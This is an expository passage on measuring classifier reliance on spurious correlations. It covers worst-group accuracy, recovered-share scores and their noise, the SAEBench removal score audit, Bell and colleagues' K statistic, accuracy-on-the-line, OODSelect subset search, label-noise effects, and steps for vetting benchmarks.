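**Average accuracy** is the share of all test examples that the model gets right. It depends on how many examples follow the training correlation (see the formula for mixed test sets). In SpuCoMNIST, 99.5% of the examples in each class have that class's background colour. With the easiest colour patches, standard training had an average accuracy of 99.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 0.0%. An average is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the group proportions.

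**Worst-group accuracy** is the lowest accuracy on any single group. It exposes failures like that one, but it doesn't show which group failed, why it failed, or how the other groups did. On Waterbirds without pretraining, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 12.8% to 50.7% while average accuracy fell from 88.5% to 65.1%. The network had mostly stopped relying on the background without learning much about birds, but the result would look like a success if only worst-group accuracy were reported.

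**The gap between unconfounded and reversed test sets** is the accuracy on the first minus the accuracy on the second. If a and b are again the accuracies on agreeing and conflicting examples, and the share of agreeing examples is 50% in one set and 5% in the other, the gap is

0.45 × (a − b)

With a = 0.97 and b = 0.30, the gap is 30 points. If the reversed set had no agreeing examples, the same model would have a gap of 33.5 points, so gaps from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. A gap can also be small because the model guesses, or negative because it overcorrects, so papers should report both accuracies with the gap.

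**The share of lost accuracy recovered** compares a corrected model with the original model and with an oracle, usually a model trained on unconfounded data:

(after − before) / (oracle − before)

(This oracle is a model, and has nothing to do with oracle selection.) In the Bias in Bios test, the original classifier identified 61.9% of professions, SHIFT raised this to 88.5% by removing features, and a classifier trained on balanced data reached 93.0%. The score is

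(88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6 / 31.1 ≈ 0.86

A score of 0 means no improvement, and a score of 1 means that the corrected model matches the oracle. Scores can fall outside this range. A harmful correction gets a negative score, and SHIFT with retraining reached 93.1%, which corresponds to a score slightly above 1.

Because the recovered share is calculated from average accuracy, it can hide poor accuracy on individual groups. Choosing the features with balanced labels instead of by hand also gave an average accuracy of 88.5%, and therefore the same score of 0.86. Applying the formula to worst-group accuracy gives 0.76 for the features chosen by hand and 0.57 for those chosen with labels.

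The score also becomes unstable when the original model is already close to the oracle, since the denominator is then small. Write R for the score and D for oracle − before. If the three accuracies have independent standard errors, the standard error of R is approximately

√( SE_after² + (1 − R)² · SE_before² + R² · SE_oracle² ) / D

If each accuracy has a standard error of one point, the SHIFT score has a standard error of about 0.04. If R were the same but the original model and the oracle were only five points apart, the score's standard error would be about 0.26, making it nearly useless for comparing methods.

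### Small groups and wide error bars

If a model is right with probability p on each image in a group of n, its measured accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). SpuCoAnimals has 25 validation images in each minority group and 500 test images in every group. For a model whose true accuracy on a group is 40%:

| Images in the group | Standard error | Range that covers about 95% of results |
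|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.8 points | 21% to 59% |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 30% to 50% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 36% to 44% |

Halving the sampling error in a measured accuracy takes four times as many images. In Delzer and Bender's scarce-data comparison, most minority groups had two validation images, so the accuracy measured on them was too coarse to guide tuning.

Measured worst-group accuracy tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy numbers. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of four groups. Its measured worst-group accuracy will average about 72% with 25 images per group and about 78% with 500. The same model can therefore get different worst-group scores on two benchmarks just because their groups differ in size.

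Searching over settings inflates the selected model's validation accuracy, because it favours models that score well by chance, and 25 validation images are too few to prevent this. If 20 models each classify 40% of a minority group correctly and their errors are independent, the best will score around 58% on 25 images from that group. A paper should therefore report the selected model's accuracy on data that wasn't used to select it.

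To compare two models, it helps to look at the images on which they disagree. Suppose models A and B are tested on the same 500 images, and A alone is right on 40 of them and B alone on 20. A leads by 4 points, with a standard error of √60/500, or about 1.5 points. If the models' errors were independent, the standard error would be about 3 points, and a 4-point lead would be weak evidence that A is better. Publishing each model's prediction for every test image lets others calculate the standard error from the disagreements.

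These formulas cover only the error from sampling test images. Accuracy also varies between training runs. On SpuCoAnimals, DFR's worst-group accuracy was 42.6% with a spread of 7.8 points between runs, over three times the error from sampling 500 images. More training runs would therefore improve the precision of that estimate far more than additional test images would.

### The spurious correlation removal score

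Researchers also use the recovered share to compare the sparse autoencoders that supply SHIFT's features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test for this purpose:

1. Train a classifier on fully confounded texts, such as the Bias in Bios training set.
2. Find the N autoencoder features that matter most to a second classifier, one trained to detect the confounder.
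3. Set those features to zero and measure the first classifier's accuracy on balanced texts.
4. Compute the recovered share.

A good autoencoder should keep gender and profession in separate features, so that removing a few gender features corrects the classifier's gender bias without harming its predictions of profession. Another version replaces SHIFT's human judge with a language model. Scores with and without the language model were closely correlated (0.81), so the cheaper version without it seemed good enough.

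The **spurious correlation removal score** later became part of SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. SAEBench computes it on two datasets and for several values of N, from 2 to 500. In an audit of SAEBench, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, concludes that researchers should stop using this score to evaluate autoencoders. These are some of the results at two settings:

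| | 10 features removed | 500 features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average score over five runs | 0.174 | 0.351 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.008 (4.4%) | 0.022 (6.2%) |
| Smallest reliable difference between two single runs | 0.031 | 0.086 |
| Rank correlation with true quality | +0.65 | −0.64 |

The first three rows come from running the test five times, with different random seeds, on one autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B. The noise was roughly 3–6% of the score across all values of N. The smallest reliable difference is 3.93 standard deviations, which accounts for the noise in both scores and the uncertainty of estimating that noise from only five runs. At 500 features, this is a quarter of the score. Averaging three runs of each autoencoder lowers the smallest reliable difference to about 2.3 standard deviations by Chanin's formula, although the paper gives 1.6.

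The thresholds are only a guide for other autoencoders. With one autoencoder for the small model GPT-2, the standard deviation at 500 features was 0.060, which would put the threshold near 0.24, about the size of the average score. A SAEBench test that uses 113 datasets instead of two had noise of only about 0.2%, but it also trains its classifiers more carefully, so the number of datasets may not fully explain the lower noise.

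Chanin also followed four autoencoders through training. At 500 features, the score fell for all four during training, while their reconstruction of the model's activations kept improving. At 10 features, the usual setting, it fell for two of the four. Karvonen and colleagues had reported that scores rise during training, but the two results may be compatible. Karvonen and colleagues trained for about 200 million tokens (short pieces of text), and most of the increase came in the first 20 million. Chanin trained for 1.5 billion tokens and excluded the first 100 million when measuring the decline.

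The last row of the table comes from artificial activations built from known features, which makes it possible to calculate how well each of 35 autoencoders recovered them. Autoencoders that recovered the features better tended to score higher when 10 features were removed but lower when 500 were removed. One plausible reason for the lower scores is that a better autoencoder has fewer features devoted to the confounder, so most of the 500 carry something else that the classifier needs. Even at 10 features, a perfect autoencoder made from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The correlation at 10 features also ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across three variants of the artificial data, though each of these figures is based on only five autoencoders.

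The score separates working autoencoders from broken ones. When Chanin scrambled an autoencoder's output directions or replaced its weights with random ones, the score dropped from 0.208 to about zero. The score is much less useful for choosing between similar designs. Among four variants of one design, each trained with three seeds, a different variant scored highest with each seed at the usual setting.

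Researchers still report the score. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) use it in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* to study language models trained repeatedly on their own output, but only to supplement a test of how much information the top few features carry. They give results at several values of N, which is more informative than using a single value because the audit found that the choice of N can reverse a ranking.

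The audit does not undermine the SHIFT result, which directly measures one classifier on balanced data. The recovered share only puts that result on a different scale. The audit's criticism applies to treating a higher recovered share as evidence of a better autoencoder, because the share also depends on how the classifier learned, how the features were ranked and how many were removed. In one of Chanin's runs, changing just the number of examples per training step from 16 to 64 lowered the score's correlation with true quality from 0.79 to 0.54.

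The same problem can arise when a benchmark uses recovered shares to rank debiasing methods. Every method should start from the same faulty models and use the same oracle, and the ranking should hold across several seeds and strengths of correction. If the score is meant to measure the quality of one component, such as an autoencoder or a set of inferred group labels, the benchmark's builder can substitute a perfect version of that component and check that it ranks highest.

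## Checking that the benchmark measures reliance on the confounder

If two benchmarks both measure how well methods handle spurious correlations, they should rank the methods in a similar order. Bell and colleagues checked this using published worst-group accuracies from SubpopBench, an earlier comparison of 22 methods. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, and negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, which has photographs of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass or rock. For example, DFR ranked first on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++.

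The methods had room to differ on both datasets. Their worst-group accuracies averaged 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points. Results also disagree about which method is best on a single dataset. In Bell and colleagues' own results, which follow SubpopBench's procedure, LISA rather than DFR is the best method on Waterbirds. LISA trains on blends of pairs of examples.

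When benchmarks disagree, researchers usually average a method's scores over all of them. Averaging makes sense only if the benchmarks measure the same thing.

### Three requirements

Bell and colleagues set three requirements for a benchmark of this kind:

1. Standard training must fail. They measure how much its accuracy varies between groups, since a model that does equally well in every group has no fault to correct.
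2. Different methods must get different scores. They measure how much worst-group accuracy varies between methods.
3. The benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones. They call two benchmarks similar if the spurious correlation adds about the same difficulty to both, which they measure with a statistic called K. For each benchmark, they plot its agreement with every other benchmark against the difference in K and measure how steeply agreement falls.

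These are the results for four datasets. MultiNLI (also known as MNLI) is a collection of sentence pairs, with negation words as the confounder. ImageNetBG is the set of ImageNet photographs that Xiao and colleagues used to study backgrounds, grouped into nine broad classes.

| Benchmark | K | Standard deviation between groups | Standard deviation between methods | Fall in agreement per unit of K | Verdict |
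|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | Meets all three |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 | Meets all three |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 | Fails the third |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | Fails all three |

CelebA passes, but Bell and colleagues firmly oppose using it. They argue that its binary gender labels, which annotators assigned by appearance, reinforce views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

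The verdicts come without numerical cut-offs. ImageNetBG fails the second requirement with a standard deviation of 2.16 points, while another dataset passes with 2.96. Some of this variation comes from differences between training runs, so a spread of two or three points may not reflect a real difference between methods.

A few very bad methods can also inflate the standard deviation, as Bell and colleagues acknowledge. This may have happened with MultiNLI. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) lists worst-group accuracies for standard training and two other methods, JTT and AFR. In that order, the accuracies are 68.1%, 72.6% and 73.4% on MultiNLI, and 47.2%, 81.1% and 82.0% on CelebA. The standard deviation of these three scores is about 3 points on MultiNLI and 20 on CelebA, whereas Bell and colleagues report similar standard deviations for the two datasets. It is worth plotting the individual scores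 before relying on their standard deviation.

### K: the difficulty that the confounder adds

How much a confounder harms a model depends on how strongly it is correlated with the label, how easily the model can learn it, and how easily the model can learn the intended feature. Mutual information, a common measure of spurious correlation, captures only the first. If someone replaced every background in Waterbirds with noise but kept the group labels, the mutual information between the label and the recorded background would stay the same, although the background would no longer help a model.

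K depends on the model as well as the data. To calculate it, Bell and colleagues train two networks of the same type, one in the standard way and one with each training example weighted by N/n, where N is the size of the training set and n is the size of the example's group. In Waterbirds, a landbird on land gets a weight of 4,795/3,498, or about 1.4, and a waterbird on land gets 4,795/56, or about 86.

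Both networks then predict the labels of the test images in the worst group. If p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that a network gives to the correct label of image i, the probability that it gives to all the correct labels together is the product of these values. K is the logarithm of the ratio between the two products, and taking logarithms turns the products into a sum:

K = log [ P(labels | images, reweighted network) / P(labels | images, standard network) ]

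= Σᵢ [ log p_reweighted(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log p_standard(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

The published values are presumably averages per image, because they are so small. Suppose the standard network gives a typical waterbird on land a 20% probability of being a waterbird, and the reweighted network gives it 75%. The natural logarithm of 0.75/0.20 is 1.32, which is the published value for Waterbirds. The value for CelebA, 2.39, corresponds to a ratio of about 11. A K of zero means that reweighting made no difference, and a negative K means that it made predictions for the worst group less accurate or less confident.

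Bell and colleagues checked K by altering datasets in ways that should change it. K rose when they strengthened the spurious correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA. In Waterbirds, it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds or replaced them with plain grey, and rose when they added noise to the birds. They also built two datasets. Citybirds puts the birds from Waterbirds in urban and rural scenes, and its K is also 1.32. Animals vs. Plants has the same group sizes as Waterbirds, but the attribute is whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe. A simple classifier could not detect the region, so the attribute should be nearly useless as a shortcut, and K is only 0.22.

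### What a low K can hide

K requires a confounder label for every training image, and its reliability depends on the accuracy of those labels. When Bell and colleagues flipped some of the labels at random, K became less able to detect the spurious correlation. ImageNetBG is an extreme case because SubpopBench has no background labels for it, so the methods use class labels instead. Weighting by class cannot correct for backgrounds, so K was almost bound to be near zero. Yet Xiao and colleagues' network for the same nine classes relied heavily on backgrounds. Bell and colleagues have good reason to reject ImageNetBG in this form, but its K is not evidence that networks ignore backgrounds.

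For text, a benchmark builder could get the missing labels from the short programs that Ravuru and Srivastava use to detect surface patterns. Errors in these labels would tend to lower K, so a low K would be less informative than a high one.

K also depends on the reweighted network being a good reference. If reweighting fails, K is low even when the spurious correlation does great harm. Reweighting can fail when the network fits every training example regardless of the weights, or when the minority groups are tiny or empty. The K of −0.47 for NICO++ could therefore mean that its contexts matter little, as Bell and colleagues suggest, or that reweighting worked poorly.

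They tested the choice of reference by replacing the reweighted network with one trained by group DRO, and the two versions of K had a correlation of 0.97. Changing the learning rate or batch size gave values that correlated above 0.9 with the originals. But group DRO uses the same group labels and the same few minority images as reweighting, so both can fail for the same reason. In a controlled benchmark, it is better to train the reference network on unconfounded data of the same size. If this network does much better on the worst group and the reweighted one does not, the confounder matters and reweighting has failed to correct for it.

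Because K uses probabilities, a few confident mistakes can dominate it. Suppose the reweighted network gives the correct label a probability of 80% on every example in the worst group. The standard network does the same on nine-tenths of the examples but gives the correct label only 0.1% on the rest. K is then 0.1 × log(0.8/0.001), or 0.67. If the standard network gave the correct label 40% on that tenth instead, K would be 0.07, although the network's accuracy in a two-class task would be the same. A paper should therefore report worst-group accuracy for both networks alongside K.

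Bell and colleagues say that K values from different types of network are not comparable, which weakens their case against MultiNLI. They used BERT for text and ResNet-50 for images. Their only other text benchmark is CivilComments, and a slope needs more than one comparison, so the slope for MultiNLI must include image datasets. The negative K is more direct evidence that reweighting for negation words does little to help BERT. They object only to using MultiNLI for this purpose. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* still counts it among the "widely adopted" benchmarks for spurious correlations.

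The high slope for Waterbirds has a problem too. Citybirds contains the same kinds of birds in groups of the same size, so it was likely to agree with Waterbirds whatever K measures. The pair has a K difference of zero and probably makes both slopes steeper.

Two benchmarks can also agree just because some models are better at everything. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) controls for this when comparing test sets for language models. For each test set, it predicts a model's accuracy on that set from its accuracy on familiar data and subtracts the prediction from the actual accuracy. It then measures how well these differences correlate from one test set to another. The same adjustment would make Bell and colleagues' third requirement stricter, because agreement explained by accuracy on familiar data would no longer count.

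### Accuracy on the line

Another way to check a benchmark is to test many models on it and plot each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that the points often lie close to a rising line. They saw this pattern in variants of the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in satellite images and wildlife photographs, and in a synthetic task about the position of objects. It held across network designs, settings, training set sizes and training times, but was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for the Camelyon17 tissue images.

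The axes of such plots usually show the probit of accuracy, written Φ⁻¹(accuracy), which converts a percentage into standard deviations of a normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. Accuracy on the line then means that some slope a and small error ε satisfy the following for every model:

| Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) − a · Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) | ≤ ε

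Models that do best on familiar data usually also do well on shifted data, and some researchers concluded from this that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. A harmful spurious correlation raises accuracy on familiar data and lowers it on shifted data, so if such correlations were common, the models that do best on familiar data should often do badly on shifted data. The finding by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that carefully tuned standard training matches specialized methods seemed to support this conclusion.

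The argument assumes that the shifted data would reveal a harmful correlation if a model had learned one. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) reply that most popular test sets would not reveal it. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states the main condition in words: the spurious correlation must reverse in the test data, or its signal must become weak enough relative to its noise.

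### How large the shift has to be

An invented example shows what "sufficiently weak" means. Suppose each patient has two measurements. The intended feature averages +1 in sick patients and −1 in healthy ones. In the training data, the confounder averages +2 and −2. Both vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1, independently of each other, and the classes are balanced. The most accurate linear rule for the training data adds the intended feature to twice the confounder. If the confounder's average in sick patients changes from 2 to m at test time, and its average in healthy patients changes to −m, the accuracy of this rule is

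Φ( (1 + 2m) / √5 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rule that uses only the intended feature has an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84.1%, whatever m is.

| Confounder's average in sick patients at test (m) | Rule using both | Rule using the intended feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 2, as in training | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 91.0% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 81.4% | 84.1% |
| 0, unconfounded | 67.3% | 84.1% |
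| −2, reversed | 9.0% | 84.1% |

The two rules are equally accurate when m is about 0.62. If the confounder loses half its strength, the rule that relies on it becomes less accurate but is still the better of the two, and a plot of the two models slopes upward. The plot slopes downward only if the confounder loses more than about two-thirds of its strength, though the correlation does not have to reverse. Adding noise to the confounder can also make the plot slope downward, but with m still at 2, the confounder's standard deviation would have to rise from 1 to more than about 2.4.

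A new hospital or camera may therefore shift the data without testing whether a model relies on the confounder. Salaudeen and colleagues call such test sets misspecified for this purpose. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a summary of their work by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, reports that they audited image datasets from two widely used benchmark collections, DomainBed and WILDS. Many showed accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also tended to have higher accuracy on shifted data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the correlation between the two accuracies for two DomainBed datasets on their usual shifted test sets. It is 0.81 for PACS, which has objects in four artistic styles, and 0.89 for Terra Incognita,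 which has animals photographed by automatic cameras.

Colored MNIST with its reversed test set meets the condition only if every training environment has the opposite correlation between colour and label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows this by adding a fourth environment to the usual three. When the added environment had a weaker form of the usual training correlation, accuracy in the worst environment remained far below the median. When it had a reversed correlation, similar to that of the reversed test environment, the worst accuracy came much closer to the median; models trained on that added environment had already seen the colours reversed.

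Salaudeen and colleagues found few well-specified datasets. They recommend looking for events that change the correlation naturally, such as a pandemic. According to the Stanford HAI article, they also found spurious correlations to be a concern in CivilComments, a text dataset, so the problem is not limited to images.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting accuracy under distribution shift without labelled test data. The methods failed on datasets whose groups have a strong spurious correlation, but they worked when the groups were the seven object categories of PACS, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. So there is no good substitute for labelled minority examples in the test set.

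### Searching for a hidden failure: OODSelect

Even when a test set contains the right examples, an average score can also hide reliance on the confounder. In one task from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a classifier trains on texts in which an actor cue correlates with the label. Standard training scored 75.9% without the cue, 87.0% when the cue agreed with the label and 57.4% when it disagreed. IRM scored 71.6%, 72.6% and 67.1% in the same conditions. Standard training is three points ahead on the average of the three conditions, but almost ten points behind when the cue disagrees with the label.

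Those texts came with the conditions labelled. In their 2025 paper on aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues look for similar failures where nobody has labelled the confounder. Their method, OODSelect, searches a shifted test set for examples on which the models that do better on familiar data do worse:

1. Train a large and varied set of models on the familiar data, and record each one's accuracy on held-out familiar data.
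2. Record whether each model classifies each shifted example correctly.
3. Choose a subset size S and find the S examples that give the lowest correlation, across models, between familiar accuracy and accuracy on the subset.

Trying every possible subset would take too long, so the method gives each example j a number sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts these numbers by gradient descent to minimize

correlation(familiar accuracy, accuracy on the selected examples) + λ · (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

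The second term keeps the total close to S. Both accuracies are in probits.

The table gives the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues found with a correlation below −0.3.

| Shifted test set | Models trained | Examples | Largest subset found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
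| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the task was to tell images with any finding from those without one. The correlation was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. Accuracy on the remaining 16,433 images must therefore rise steeply enough with familiar accuracy to outweigh the fall on the subset. On Terra Incognita, a subset of 1,000 images had a correlation of −0.77. The method doesn't always find a large subset, since on PACS the correlation was already close to zero with 60% of the images selected.

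### Could the search create the effect?

A search over thousands of examples can easily produce a negative correlation from noise. Suppose 1,000 models guess at random on 10,000 images. On about half the images, whether a model guesses correctly will, by chance, have a slightly negative correlation with its familiar accuracy, averaging about −0.025. If each model's results are averaged over just those 5,000 images, the random variation largely cancels while the small negative correlations add up, and the correlation between familiar accuracy and accuracy on the selected images is about −0.87. For 1,000 new models that also guess at random, the correlation on the same images would be close to zero.

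Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by splitting the models into three separate sets, one for choosing the examples, one for tuning the search and one for measuring the final correlation. In a stricter version, the models used for the search and for the final measurement come from different families of network, such as ResNets and vision transformers. The stricter version changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusions. Rank correlations, which depend less on outlying models, gave similar results.

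They also compared the selected subsets with two kinds of control. Random subsets kept the full set's strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had correlations near zero, so the search had not simply collected the hardest images. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than independent random choices would.

These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that a spurious correlation is responsible. Wrong labels in the shifted data could have the same effect. If an image of a diseased lung is labelled "no finding", a good model is more likely than a poor one to be marked wrong. Accuracy on such images therefore falls as accuracy on the familiar data rises, even for new models. The control with the most misclassified images doesn't rule this out, because nearly every model gets those images wrong, which leaves little difference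 between models to correlate with anything. If all models were about equally accurate on the other images, the overall correlation could be negative even if only a fairly small share of the 55,000 labels were wrong. Different labelling rules at the new hospital would cause the same problem.

According to the hospital's records, the subset differs from the full set in the patients' sex and race, in the presence of support devices such as tubes, and in the rate of one group of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs (68% against 61%). The share of images without findings is nearly the same (39% against 38%). These differences suggest that the subset is not arbitrary, but they don't identify a confounder. Salaudeen and colleagues also asked language and vision models to describe what the selected photographs had in common, but the descriptions were unreliable.

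A correlation that helps on the full shifted set can still count as spurious, because relying on it can make predictions worse for a large and recognizable part of the population, and the mix of patients may change. The model with the best overall score is the right choice for someone who cares only about average accuracy on the same mix. A benchmark builder can look for a confounder in a subset found by OODSelect, but someone still has to inspect the labels, propose an attribute and test it with a controlled edit or a balanced sample.

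### Label noise can reverse the line

A downward slope can also come from errors in the training labels. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks to fit every image in versions of Colored MNIST with different amounts of label noise. The test images had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Models that did better on familiar data also did better on the test images when there was little label noise, but did worse on them when there was more.

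The same happened with satellite images in which the geographic region was correlated with the label. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 models, some on data in which each label had a 50% chance of being corrupted. Among models that fitted all the noisy labels, accuracy on familiar data was negatively correlated with accuracy on shifted data. Among models trained on clean labels, the correlation was positive, even though the region still predicted the label. It was weaker but still positive among models that had not fitted all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early.

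The explanation starts with the fact that the intended feature can't account for a wrong label. To fit one, a network has to use other properties of the image. Each of these may have little effect on familiar data, but a shift can push many of them in a harmful direction at once. Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier. Suppose it uses n irrelevant features with weights between τ and M, and the shift moves these features against the weights by an average of γ, with random variation σ. If C is the highest score the classifier gives to any familiar example, and C is less than nτγ, an example with a positive score gets a negative one after the shift with a probability of at least

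1 − exp( −n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²) )

With τ, M and σ all equal to 1, γ = 0.3 and C = 5, this is 63% for 50 irrelevant features and over 99.9% for 200. More training data can lower shifted accuracy, because the same error rate means more wrong labels to memorize. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised familiar accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy.

The results on clean labels seem to conflict with the claim that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift exposes the confounder. Both can hold if the shifts were too small to expose it, and in the Colored MNIST experiment the link between colour and label weakened but did not reverse. Neither direction of the slope is conclusive, because an upward slope may mean that the shift is too small to reveal reliance on the confounder, and a downward slope may partly reflect memorized label errors. Using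 methods that resist label noise is not an easy solution either, since *Understanding Domain Generalization* found no clear evidence that such resistance improves performance in general.

### Accepting a benchmark and matching it to a problem

A builder who can control the confounder can test a new benchmark in this order:

1. Train one standard network on the confounded data and another on unconfounded data of the same size, and test both on balanced groups. Reject the benchmark if the first network does about as well as the second in every group. If both do badly, the task is too hard or the training set too small.
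2. Calculate K twice, with the reweighted network and with the unconfounded network as the reference. If only the second value is high, keep the benchmark, but describe it as one on which reweighting fails.
3. Run several methods with several seeds each. Reject the benchmark as a way of ranking methods if scores vary as much between seeds as between methods. It may still be useful for showing that none of them works.
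4. Plot familiar against shifted accuracy for a few dozen models that differ in design and training. With 30 models, a measured correlation of −0.60 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.79 to −0.31. If the slope is upward, check how far the spurious correlation weakens at test time, and plot the minority groups separately.
5. If the slope is downward and some training labels may be wrong, repeat the plot with corrected labels or with models that stopped training early. If the slope turns upward, memorized errors were part of the cause.
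6. Compare the ranking of methods with the ranking on an accepted benchmark that has a similar K for the same type of network. Adjust for familiar accuracy first.

When a dataset is collected from real sources, the builder may be unable to create the unconfounded training set. The builder then has to rely on K from the reweighted network, and should treat a low K as inconclusive.

To choose a method for a real problem, Bell and colleagues recommend calculating K for one's own data and using the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. They tested this approach on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new problem. They compared it with always using group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and with always using simple resampling, which had the best average over the valid ones. Choosing the method by closest K gave the highest worst-group accuracy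 on four datasets and tied for the highest on a fifth.

However, the gains were small, and there was a large loss on MetaShift, where the recommended method scored 72.3%, against 80.0% for resampling. Following the closest benchmark was half a point worse than always resampling when averaged over all eight datasets, but half a point better without MetaShift. K alone is therefore a weak guide. It also makes sense to look for a benchmark with a similar number of minority examples, the same kind of pretraining and the same access to group labels. The two or three methods that do best on that benchmark can then be run, along with resampling, on a labelled sample of the real data.

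Sometimes classifiers do worse on one group for reasons other than reliance on a confounder. Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from around the world, and image classifiers do worse on those from non-Western regions. Its K is low, and the methods chosen by the three rules scored 58.7%, 58.8% and 59.3% in the worst region. Bell and colleagues question whether methods designed for spurious correlations are the right way to close the gap between regions.
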